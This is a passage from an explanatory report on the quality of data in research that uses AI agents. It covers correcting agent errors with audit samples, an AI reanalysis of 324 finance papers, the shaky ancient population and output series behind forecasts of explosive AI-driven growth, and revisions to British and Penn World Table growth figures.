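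Repeated runs of one model are weaker evidence still, because every run comes from the same training. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed hard science questions, each of which students had put to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models get far more of these questions right, so the 48% doesn't describe current agents. In all the comparisons, the majority answer was somewhat more likely to be correct when more of the answers agreed.

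### Correcting an estimate with an audit sample

An audit sample can do more than measure the error rate. It also shows how far the agent's values are from the truth on average, and a researcher can use that gap to correct the entries nobody checked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

corrected average = agent's average + average of (true value − agent's value) in the audit sample

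Suppose a ministry wants to know what share of employees use AI at the average company. It picks 2,200 companies at random, and an agent finds a figure for each. People then check a random 200 of these figures. The agent's average for the 2,000 unchecked companies is 34%. For the 200 checked companies, the agent's average is 33% and the true average is 28%, so the agent's figures are 5 points too high on average. Subtracting those 5 points from 34% gives a corrected estimate of 29%.

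The correction is itself uncertain, because another 200 companies would have given a slightly different gap. The 95% range is

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of the gaps ÷ number checked + variance of the agent's values ÷ number unchecked)

If the gaps have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 12 points, the agent's values one of 20 and the true values one of 21, the ministry can choose among three estimates:

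| Estimate | Average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's values, uncorrected | 34% | 33.1% to 34.9% |
| The 200 checked companies alone | 28% | 25.1% to 30.9% |
| Agent's values, corrected | 29% | 27.1% to 30.9% |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest range but is almost certainly wrong, because the range ignores the agent's bias. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 480 checked companies, so the agent saved the ministry about 280 checks. A very erratic agent would not help. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 25 points, the corrected range would be 3.6 points on either side, wider than the 2.9 points from the checked companies alone.

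The method works with any agent, however it makes its mistakes, but only under certain conditions:

- The checked entries must be a random sample from the same population as the rest. Checking only the large companies would give the wrong gap for the small ones.
- The checkers' values must be right. If the agent and the checkers both trust the same mistaken website, the gap will be zero.
- The agent must not have learned from the audit. If researchers improve its instructions until it does well on the 200 checked companies, the gap there will be smaller than elsewhere.
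- The sample must be large enough to represent the errors. If two entries in 2,000 are a thousand times too large, a sample of 200 will probably contain neither, so people should check the most influential entries separately.

The correction also can't replace missing rows. If the original list leaves out companies that went bankrupt, the corrected average describes only the survivors.

The same idea works for a regression. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, advise researchers to run the regression on the agent's values, run it again on the errors in the audit sample, and subtract the second slope from the first. (Their formula has a plus sign, but their text correctly describes subtraction.) In the reversed example above, the agent's data show a difference of −2 points between subsidy countries and the others. An audit would find that the errors differ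 by −4 points, and subtracting this gives the true difference, −2 − (−4) = +2.

Ludwig and colleagues tested this on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained people had sorted by topic. In each simulation, they drew 5,000 bills, used a model's topic labels and revealed the human labels for only 250. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of model, instructions and research question.

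With GPT-5-nano's uncorrected labels, the 95% ranges contained the true result 78% of the time in the median combination and about 39% of the time in some of the worst. After correction, these figures rose to 93% and 91%. The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the human labels alone. These bills suited the method well because people had already agreed on how to classify them.

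Human labels alone can also mislead if there are too few of them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of how often a model's labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions, found a risk of about 20% even with 1,000 human labels and no model labels. The risk was 31–50% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

### An AI reanalysis of 324 finance papers

Even a dataset without errors can support different conclusions, depending on which cases researchers include, how they define the outcome and which statistical method they use. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) used agents to measure how much published results depend on these choices. It covered 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a new law that affects some companies and not others.

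For each paper, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rebuilt the data where necessary and tried to reproduce the main result. They then listed every choice that could affect it. The median paper had 26 choices with a total of 215 options. Another agent rejected the options it considered invalid, picked the four to eight most important choices and combined their remaining options in every possible way. This gave a median of 192 versions per analysis and 62,409 in total. The agents had to finalize the list of versions before running any of them, so they couldn't pick the ones with convenient results.

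Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. Gao and Xiao counted such a claim as holding in a version if the effect was in the published direction and had a p-value below 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that strong less than 10% of the time.

| Result | Average share of versions |
|---|---|
| Published direction, p-value below 0.10 | 25% |
| Published direction, p-value of 0.10 or more | 43% |
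| Opposite direction | 31% |

The direction held up more often than the statistical significance, but 68% is not high when random guessing would get the direction right half the time. Almost a quarter of the claims held in no version, and 12 held in every version.

In 50 papers, a single choice determined the result. In one of them, the claim held in every version of the analysis that used one statistical method, but in only 2% of the versions that used another. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome, which is the kind of decision that a codebook specifies for a research agent.

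A low share doesn't show that a claim is false. Some options add noise to the data, which can make a true effect lose its significance. The rebuilt data also account for part of the result. The agents found the authors' own data or code for only 20 papers. For the rest, they used current versions of the databases, which may have changed since the authors used them.

| Claims | Main result reproduced |
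|---|---|
| With the authors' data or code | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Without them | 113 of 287 (39%) |
| All | 128 of 305 (42%) |

When the agents failed to reproduce a result, their sample usually differed from the published one. In 87% of the failures where Gao and Xiao could compare the number of observations, it was off by more than 1%. The claims that the agents did reproduce held in 41% of versions on average, against 14% for the rest. The 25% average therefore reflects both results that depend on the authors' choices and data that the agents couldn't rebuild. It is hard to say how much each problem contributes, because only 18 claims came with the authors' materials, and authors who share their work may also be more careful.

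The reproduced claims held less often as more choices in the analysis changed. Under the agents' choice of significance test, 81% of these claims held in the published version of the analysis. With one choice changed, claims held in 64% of versions on average, and with three or more changed, they held in 47%.

The agents may have made mistakes of their own. Other agents and automatic scripts checked each step and found critical errors in the work on 49 papers. The system corrected these, but 108 less severe problems remained in the work on 69 papers. The checking agents ran on the same two models as the agents they checked, so they may have missed mistakes that those models tend to make. Gao and Xiao ran the agents on each paper only once, so they don't know how much the results would change if a second set of agents chose the options.

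## Population and output series behind forecasts of explosive growth

An audit sample is useful only if people can find out the true values. Nobody can find out how many people were alive in the year 1, yet reconstructed series covering that year and much earlier ones support a well-known argument about AI. The argument is that growth in world output has sped up over thousands of years, so it may speed up sharply again, most likely because of AI. Open Philanthropy defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate.

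To test the argument, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put together a series of world output since 10,000 BCE. It implies these average growth rates:

| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04% |
| 1–1500 | 0.08% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% |

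Growth rose from each period to the next until 1973 and has been slower since.

### The growth equation

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the long rise. A larger population has more new ideas. In a farming society, better ideas mean more food, so more children survive, and the larger population then has new ideas faster. Income per person stayed near subsistence for most of history, so Kremer mostly used population as a stand-in for output.

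Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, illustrates the feedback with an economy that uses one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology to produce one unit of output. If people invest enough to double the first three, output doubles. If they also double technology, output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much, so in the next generation all four inputs triple and output rises ninefold.

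A short equation describes this kind of growth:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If growth starts at 3% a year, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 33 years, so output would reach infinity by then.

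Any B above 0 leads to infinity in the end. Without random shocks, the time left is

years left = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

| B | Growth rate after output doubles (from 3%) | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 30 | 33 |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 55 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 150 | 167 |
| 0 | 3.0% | Never | Never |

Kremer estimated B at 1 or slightly higher for population, and Roodman estimated it at 0.55 for output. The 95% range around Roodman's estimate is about 0.46 to 0.65, which corresponds to 51 to 73 years. That range covers only statistical uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

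Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. Roodman treats the projection of infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. When Roodman's model included natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed.

### Dates for infinity

Equations of this kind have a poor record of predicting dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted, apparently tongue in cheek, that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fitted a similar curve to world output. That curve reaches infinity in 1972, but actual growth had begun to fall behind it around 1955. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*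 (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) put the date of infinity at 2052, plus or minus ten years.

Roodman's model adds random shocks to represent events such as epidemics and wars. In a set of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, growth took off by 3000 BCE in one but still hadn't by 5000 CE in others. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the simulations start from 2019, half reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side of that date.

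The simple formula gives about 2080 for the same B. Most of the difference comes from the starting growth rate. With Roodman's estimates of s and B, world output should have been growing by about 7% a year in 2019, but it was growing by about 3%. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth soon returning to a trend it has been below for decades.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history instead as three successive modes of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Growth jumps when a faster mode overtakes a slower one, and Hanson used the past jumps to project the next. According to Roodman, a version of the paper revised in December 2000 suggests that output will then double in days or weeks, whereas the projection that Hanson cited in 2001 was one to two years. Estimates of the next jump can easily differ this much because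 there are so few past jumps to learn from.

### The atlas behind the population figures

Roodman's preferred series has 36 values, 21 of them for years before 1500. The population figures for all 21 come from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), which Kremer also used.

McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that for north-west Africa before the 19th century there was "really nothing on which to base any calculations", but they printed estimates for the region. For Burma, they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but their figures go back to 400 BCE.

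They filled many gaps by analogy. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and they gave Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. They used the same growth figure for 35% of countries between the years 1 and 1000. They also seem to have chosen many growth rates first and calculated the populations from them, since their figures show 30% of countries growing by a round percentage between 1500 and 1600. An auditor looking for unusual patterns in the numbers would have noticed this quickly.

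Their rounding adds further errors. They rounded populations below one million to the nearest 100,000, those between one and ten million to the nearest 250,000, and larger ones more coarsely. They put Portugal's population at 900,000 in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39%, but the unrounded estimates could have risen by anything from 18% to 62%. Because the rounding errors tend to be larger for larger countries, researchers can't treat them as classical measurement error.

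For England, historians have since reconstructed the population by working backwards from the 1841 census with estimates of births, deaths and migration.

| Population growth per year, England | Atlas | Later reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

The atlas missed a half-century of stagnation in one of the world's best-documented countries, so its figures for places without such records could be much further off.

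### How one set of guesses became several sources

The economist Angus Maddison compiled the best-known database of historical population and output. He used the atlas to fill gaps after 1500 and relied on it extensively for earlier years. He made some large revisions, doubling Peru's population in the year 1000 and raising the 1500 figure for what is now the United States by 125%. But he changed only 23% of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. For Africa, he chose the atlas over older estimates because it assumed more dynamic growth. His reason was a view about the African economy rather than evidence of how many people lived there.

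A research agent that found the same number in the atlas and in Maddison's database could easily record two sources for it. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but also that their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. McEvedy and Jones wanted their totals to be consistent with earlier ones.

The same figures appear in HYDE, a database that climate modellers use. HYDE interpolates between estimates to provide evenly spaced values for every part of the world. Roodman decided against using its population figures because the interpolated values would have looked like extra information. An agent might well prefer HYDE because those values make the table look more complete.

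Economists have created still more apparent data by dividing the atlas's regions into countries and giving each country its region's growth rate. In 2011 Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian studied whether the arrival of the potato increased population in Europe, Asia and Africa. The atlas covers Africa in only 12 regions, but their dataset has 47 African countries. Copied growth rates made up 76% of the African observations.

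An economic historian later reran Nunn and Qian's baseline analysis without the African copies, and the potato's estimated effect was no longer clearly different from zero. The effect remained clear when the copies were removed on every continent, but removing Africa entirely made the estimate even smaller. The original finding therefore depends on Africa, where the population data are especially weak. The rerun doesn't show whether this is because of the copied entries or because Africa differs from the other continents in some other way.

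### The population of the world in the year 1

Forecasts of world output use world totals, so the way Africa is divided into countries doesn't affect them, but a single world total can affect them a great deal. McEvedy and Jones chose a population figure for the year 1 that was 100 million below the accepted one for the year 1000. They explained that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that, in their view, everyone accepted as the best description of population growth. A curve fitted to this figure therefore partly reproduces the one McEvedy and Jones had in mind.

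Roodman's series has 168 million people in the year 1, while Johansen and Sornette put the population 2,000 years ago at about 300 million. The table shows how changing only this figure affects population growth.

| People in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 168 million | 0.037% | 0.064% |
| 252 million (half as many again) | 0.041% | 0.037% |
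| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.025% |

Population growth speeds up after the year 1 with the first figure but slows down with either of the others, so we can't tell from the data whether growth was accelerating before 1500. The acceleration after 1500 is much clearer, because population grew by about 0.27% a year from 1500 to 1820, at least four times as fast as in any cell of the table.

### Output figures calculated from population

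The output series is based on even less independent evidence. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by $400 each (in 1990 dollars), Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income. Maddison also supplied average incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For the years in between, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person in the series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. Roodman acknowledges this problem. Output in the series rises 49-fold from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, mostly because population rises 42-fold.

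Brad De Long produced an earlier output series in 1998, which goes back a million years. He noticed that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relationship to Kremer's population figures to estimate incomes before 1820, so a faster-growing population automatically counts as richer. De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for new and better products that ordinary statistics miss. Roodman objects that products had improved before 1800 too, so adjusting only the modern period makes growth appear to accelerate more.

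Maddison later published estimates that allow a partial check of De Long's method:

| Income per person | Year 1 | Year 1000 | Year 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Long's method | $404 | $494 | $512 |
| Maddison | $467 | $453 | $566 |

De Long's and Maddison's figures differ on whether people became richer or poorer in the first thousand years. Maddison's are also reconstructions, so the comparison doesn't prove De Long wrong.

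Hanson started from De Long's series but replaced the prehistoric population figures with newer ones. One came from a 1984 paper that estimated a human population of half a million for the period between a million and 500,000 years ago. Roodman recalculated the estimate from the paper's assumption of 0.28 people per square kilometre across 34.5 million square kilometres and got 9.7 million people, about 19 times the printed figure. Kenneth Weiss, the paper's author, readily assumed that it contained an error when Roodman contacted him. The newer estimate was therefore not clearly better than the old one, and Roodman kept the older figures for the version of the series that goes back a million years.

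### How far the data errors move Roodman's forecast

Roodman tested whether errors in the early data could change the result. In one test, he divided the oldest values by 2.7 and more recent ones by progressively smaller factors. In another, he multiplied them by the same factors.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Early values lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
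| Early values raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Three values from before 10,000 BCE added | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Yearly instead of ten-yearly values after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |

Even large errors in the ancient figures barely move the date, because most of the acceleration occurred after 1500. The biggest change comes from the best data in the series, those after 1950, where using ten-yearly instead of yearly values brings the date forward by 26 years. Roodman had a sensible reason to prefer the ten-yearly values, since short-term fluctuations in the yearly ones could hide the long-term tendency to accelerate.

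The first two tests move all the early values in the same direction, so they don't test the effect of a mistake in a single year, such as the year 1. Roodman also tried De Long's series, which ends in 2000. It gave a B of 0.52 and a median date of 2022, compared with 0.60 and 2031 for Roodman's own series cut off in the same year.

The equation fits the Industrial Revolution less well. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. In similar tests, output was above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, but has been unusually low since 1990. If the equation were right, the misses would be scattered at random rather than grouped by period. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century probably broke with the earlier pattern.

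### Garfinkel's objection

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) argues that the record supports a different story at least as well, in which the growth rate rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, because something about the economy changed. If so, the rise was not part of a trend thousands of years old, and there is less reason to extend it into the future.

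Garfinkel found the early data mostly too unreliable to decide the question. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also estimated B from population figures up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes 0, which would mean no acceleration, and its upper end is just below Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel gave the result little weight because the data were poor.

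Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, on the assumption that more people leave more remains. In the studies Garfinkel collected, population in different regions grew in separate bursts, which the researchers usually linked to the start of intensive farming. A later master's thesis by someone who had worked with Garfinkel found a few jumps and long periods of stagnation, including thousands of years in China. However, its author warned that parts of the work were rushed.

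Radiocarbon evidence doesn't depend on the atlas. But the number of surviving remains also changes when people start to build, cook or bury their dead differently, which may happen just as farming arrives. Garfinkel estimated about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data provide almost no evidence about the two stories.

Garfinkel also used genetic estimates of population until a commenter pointed out that they measure "effective population size", a statistic about genetic diversity. This statistic can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one group wipes out another and takes over its land. Garfinkel accepted the correction. A research agent could make the same mistake if its codebook listed the variable only as "population".

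The strongest evidence for Garfinkel's view is independent of world totals. If larger populations simply produced more ideas, China, with about 30 times Britain's population, should have had a good chance of industrializing first. Yet historians generally think China made little technological progress in that period. Most of the economic historians Garfinkel had read describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past, though they disagree about its causes.

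### What Roodman and Christiano replied

Roodman answered that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel's main hypothesis was that the growth rate rises in proportion to output, which means a B of 1. But output reaches infinity with any B above 0, so evidence against a B of 1 is not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that whether B exceeds 0 is the more important question.

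The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He thought dropping them removes one piece of evidence for steady acceleration but leaves the rest. Growth was very slow before farming and has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with the best data. Christiano also argued that a single equation deserves more initial trust than a series of separate growth modes, because the series has more numbers that a modeller can adjust to fit the past.

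Garfinkel replied that the data since 1500 can't show which story is right, because growth would have risen during those centuries under either one. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas may also have caused part of the increase, and nothing similar has to happen again. This reply seems right, because the two stories differ mainly in what they imply about the years before 1500, for which the data are worst. Garfinkel claimed only that the two stories are about equally plausible, not that he had shown a single break to be much more likely.

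They disagreed less about the future. Roodman conceded that growth may have come in episodes, and that these may all be over. But episodic growth also allows for another jump, as Hanson's projections show. Garfinkel agreed that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, a forecaster who knew nothing else might put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That estimate has no deadline, so it is of little use for predicting growth this century. Christiano summed up the historical evidence on whether growth will accelerate rapidly soon as "maybe, maybe not", which he considered an important correction for people who assume that the future will resemble the recent past.

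Better population figures could show whether growth was already accelerating in Roman times, but they would be much less useful for predicting whether AI will make it accelerate again.

### Which AI forecasts depend on these series

| Forecast | Main inputs | Effect of errors in the ancient data |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's median date of 2047 | World output since 10,000 BCE | Changes B and the date |
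| Hanson's next growth mode | De Long's series, modified | Changes the timing and speed |
| Hanson's 45% a year with machine workers | Assumptions about computers and labour | None |
| Acemoglu's and Arnon's productivity gains | Task ratings, cost savings, labour's share | None |
| Anthropic's 1.8 points a year | Claude's estimates of time saved | None |

Only part of Open Philanthropy's report depends on the ancient data, because it combines several arguments. One is that growth has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. Another comes from economic models in which AI systems can replace workers, so that more output is invested in more machines, which produce more output. A third relies only on growth being much faster now than in the distant past. No plausible correction to the atlas would overturn that fact, but it doesn't show when explosive growth would begin.

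Tom Davidson, who wrote the report, also examined Roodman's model in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. He reports that it implies a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. He finds models of how people produce ideas more convincing. In the most plausible ones, new ideas become harder to find, so growth stays steady only if the population keeps growing. Growth speeds up if people have more children as they get richer, as they did for most of history. People in richer countries now have fewer, which can explain why growth in the leading economies has not sped up since about 1880.

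AI could restore the feedback if companies could use their profits to buy more AI workers in place of people. Whether they can depends on what AI systems can do and how much they cost, and ancient censuses contain no evidence about either.

The economic models also rest on uncertain assumptions. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount, rather than by the constant percentage usually assumed. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1% in the first year but by only 0.5% a year once it reaches 200. This corresponds to a B of −1 in the growth equation, with productivity in place of output. The finding concerns productivity, not total output, so it doesn't directly contradict Roodman's estimate. It also describes economies in which people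 did most of the work, and the forecasts of explosive growth assume that this will change.

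## Revised national accounts and the findings that changed with them

Economists have much better records for the last few centuries than for the ancient world, and they have revised their estimates several times. Each revision lets researchers check conclusions drawn from the old figures against the new ones. Of the two especially well-documented revisions, one lowered estimates of Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution, and the other changed a standard table of national incomes.

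### How Britain's growth rates fell

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the classic statistical account of British growth in 1962. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley separately found that growth in the Industrial Revolution had been slower than Deane and Cole estimated, and published joint estimates in 1992. In *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (2010), Broadberry and van Leeuwen built the first yearly series for the period by adding up the output of farms, industries and services.

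| Growth per year | GDP, Crafts and Harley | GDP, 2010 series | GDP per head, 2010 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69% | 0.63% | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64% | 0.81% | 0.19% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38% | 1.54% | 0.56% |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90% | 1.69% | 0.25% |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40% | 1.22% |
| 1700–1830 | 1.06% | 1.04% | 0.32% |

The largest downward revision to Deane and Cole's growth estimates was for the early 19th century. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares productivity estimates based on their output figures with estimates based on newer data. For 1801–1830, the newer data lower estimated growth in total factor productivity from 1.3% to 0.19% a year. They lower estimated growth in labour productivity by about one percentage point a year, compared with 0.1 points for 1760–1800. Some of the difference comes from new estimates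 of working hours, but Crafts attributes most of it to the revised output figures.

Deane and Cole's main error was in how they adjusted for price changes. By their estimates, Britain's income in current pounds rose from £232 million in 1801 to £340 million in 1831, or 1.3% a year. Prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so real growth was faster, but how much faster depends on the price index. If the index falls one percentage point a year too quickly, estimated real growth is about one point too high. Crafts considers Deane and Cole's index inappropriate.

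Another early series, Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial output, gave cotton and iron too much weight. Hoffmann had data for industries that made up 56% of industrial output, and scaled them all up to represent 100%. Suppose cotton and iron are 12% of industry and grow by 5% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Industry as a whole then grows by

0.12 × 5% + 0.88 × 1% = 1.5%

Scaling up the measured industries raises the weight of cotton and iron from 12% to 21.4% (12 ÷ 56), and the result becomes

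0.214 × 5% + 0.786 × 1% = 1.9%

Crafts and Harley scaled up only the other industries, which assumes that the unmeasured industries grew like the slower measured ones. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that the unmeasured industries included glass, pottery and chemicals, which had made real technical advances. If they are right, the corrected growth rate is somewhat too low.

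The close match between the two GDP columns is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Broadberry and van Leeuwen reused most of the revised industrial series and applied nearly the same weights. But they rebuilt the farm figures from different evidence, including farm accounts and lists of dead farmers' possessions.

| Growth in farm output per year | Crafts and Harley | 2010 series |
|---|---|---|
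| 1760–1780 | 0.13% | 0.74% |
| 1801–1830 | 1.18% | 0.45% |
| 1700–1830 | 0.68% | 0.73% |

The two sets of figures disagree about when farming grew quickly, but they nearly agree about the total over 130 years.

### What a new starting level does to growth

Average growth between two dates depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them:

growth rate = ln(last value ÷ first value) ÷ years

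If output rises from 100 to 200 in a century, growth is 0.69% a year. If researchers raise the starting level to 120, growth falls to 0.51%. The missing growth doesn't disappear, though. It moves into the century before. Suppose output was 80 in 1700 and 200 in 1900, and the only revision is to the value for 1800:

| Growth per year | With 100 in 1800 | With 120 in 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1800 | 0.22% | 0.41% |
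| 1800–1900 | 0.69% | 0.51% |
| 1700–1900 | 0.46% | 0.46% |

With the original figure, growth triples after 1800, which looks like a takeoff, but with the revised figure it rises by only a quarter. The revision changes one value by 20% and does not affect the average for the two centuries.

The same 20% revision also changes the annual growth rate less over longer periods, by about 1.8 percentage points over a decade, 0.18 points over a century and 0.02 points over a millennium.

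Accounts of British economic history changed in much the same way. Revised estimates showing slower growth after 1760 implied that people in 1760 were already richer than historians had thought, so historians looked for the beginning of growth in an earlier period.

### An AI forecast based on the Industrial Revolution

One 2026 argument for explosive growth is based on an analogy between AI and the Industrial Revolution. According to this argument, a shortage of land held back the British economy for centuries, until steam power let industry replace land with coal and growth took off. By the same reasoning, labour is the bottleneck today, and AI could remove it.

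The historical part relies on *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), which estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, mainly from wages and population rather than GDP. When more people work the same land, each extra worker produces less, so wages fall. Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. By 1630 population and wages were both back to about their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had not changed much in three centuries. After that, wages were higher than the old relationship between wages and population predicted, so productivity must have risen.

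To measure the relationship, Bouscasse and colleagues compared wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s, before and after the Black Death. In their simplest model, wages change in proportion to

productivity ÷ population^0.70

A doubling of population therefore cuts wages by 38% if productivity stays the same. If population doubles and wages don't fall, productivity must have risen by 62%.

For the years after 1760, they added data on capital and land rents. Population and capital were growing rapidly, so rents should have soared if land had remained as important as before. They rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that the weight of land in production fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860. (A weight of 0.54 means that 1% more land would raise output by 0.54%.)

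This table shows which steps of the AI argument depend on the revised GDP figures:

| Step | Main evidence | Effect of the GDP revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity began to grow around 1600 | Wages and population | None directly |
| Land became less important after 1760 | Land rents, capital, wages | None directly |
| Growth exploded around 1800 | GDP, wages and population | Still faster, but much less abrupt |
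| Steam power was the cause | Timing and energy use | Weaker, because growth was slow while steam spread |
| AI will replace labour as coal replaced land | Present-day data on AI | None |

All three versions of *When Did Growth Begin?* date the start of productivity growth to 1600, despite changes to the paper's method, but they give different growth rates. The 2021 version puts growth at 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in a 2021 post of the same title on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Another working-paper version has 3% a decade up to 1760, and the published version has 2% up to 1800. Over two centuries, 4% a decade would more than double productivity, while 2% would raise it by about half.

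The date when growth began is also uncertain. In their simple model, Bouscasse and colleagues put the chance that it began before 1640 at 59%, and before 1680 at 73%. Their results also conflict with GDP estimates. According to a 2015 book by Broadberry and four co-authors, income per head doubled between 1270 and 1700, with a persistent upward trend. Part of the doubling could have come after 1600, and people may have worked more days a year, so the two results are closer than they seem, but they still differ on whether medieval England was stagnant.

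The data can't confirm that growth took off around 1800, because Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the date of the second change in productivity growth at 1810 in advance. They also held the weight of land constant until the 1760s, when their rent and capital data begin, so their model could not have shown whether land started to lose importance in 1700.

How much productivity growth followed depends on what else is in the model:

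| Model | Productivity growth per decade after 1810 |
|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 19% |
| With capital added | 16% |
| With capital, and land's weight allowed to fall | 5% |

In the first model, nearly everything that let wages and population rise together counts as productivity, whereas in the third, much of it comes from the economy becoming less dependent on land. This supports the AI argument's main historical claim, that replacing a scarce input can speed up growth even if productivity in the narrow sense improves slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues think the choice between the labels "productivity" and "structural change" depends on how detailed a model one wants.

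The step about steam is less well supported. Crafts cites his earlier estimate that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, before the steam engine was in commercial use, and 79% in 1800, according to a table that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. Coal could therefore have relieved the shortage of land by replacing firewood, with steam becoming important only later.

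Whether "explosive" is the right word also depends on the GDP figures. In the 2010 series, British growth rose from 0.63% a year in 1700–1760 to 2.40% in 1830–1870, almost a fourfold increase over more than a century. If AI multiplied today's growth of about 3% by the same factor, world output would grow by around 11% a year. That would be extraordinary, but well short of the 30% that Open Philanthropy calls explosive. The British figures are not evidence that AI would have a larger effect than coal did, though it might.

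Revised data on British history cannot settle the last step of the argument. The argument comes with the caveats that labour's share of income has fallen little so far in the 2020s and that nobody has seriously measured how much labour the AI supply chain needs, from chip factories to power stations. A research agent would help the argument more by collecting those figures than by collecting better wage data for 1750.

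### Two versions of the Penn World Table

The Penn World Table gives comparable income figures for most countries. Converting incomes at market exchange rates makes poor countries look poorer than they are, because a haircut, for example, costs less there. The table's makers instead convert incomes using price surveys from many countries. When *Is newer better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2013) studied the table, about two thirds of research comparing countries' growth relied on it.

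"Is Newer Better?" compared version 6.1 of the Penn World Table with version 6.2, which came out four years later, in 2006. The two versions used the same main price survey, from 1996, and nearly the same method. Yet Equatorial Guinea had the slowest growth of 40 African countries from 1975 to 1999 in version 6.1 and the second fastest in version 6.2. Seven countries were among Africa's ten fastest growers in both versions, and five were among the ten slowest in both.

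In the 2009 working-paper version, Johnson and colleagues measured how much countries' growth rates changed between versions. They also tried a longer and a shorter period:

| Growth measured over | Average growth per year | Standard deviation of the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.86% | 5.39 points |
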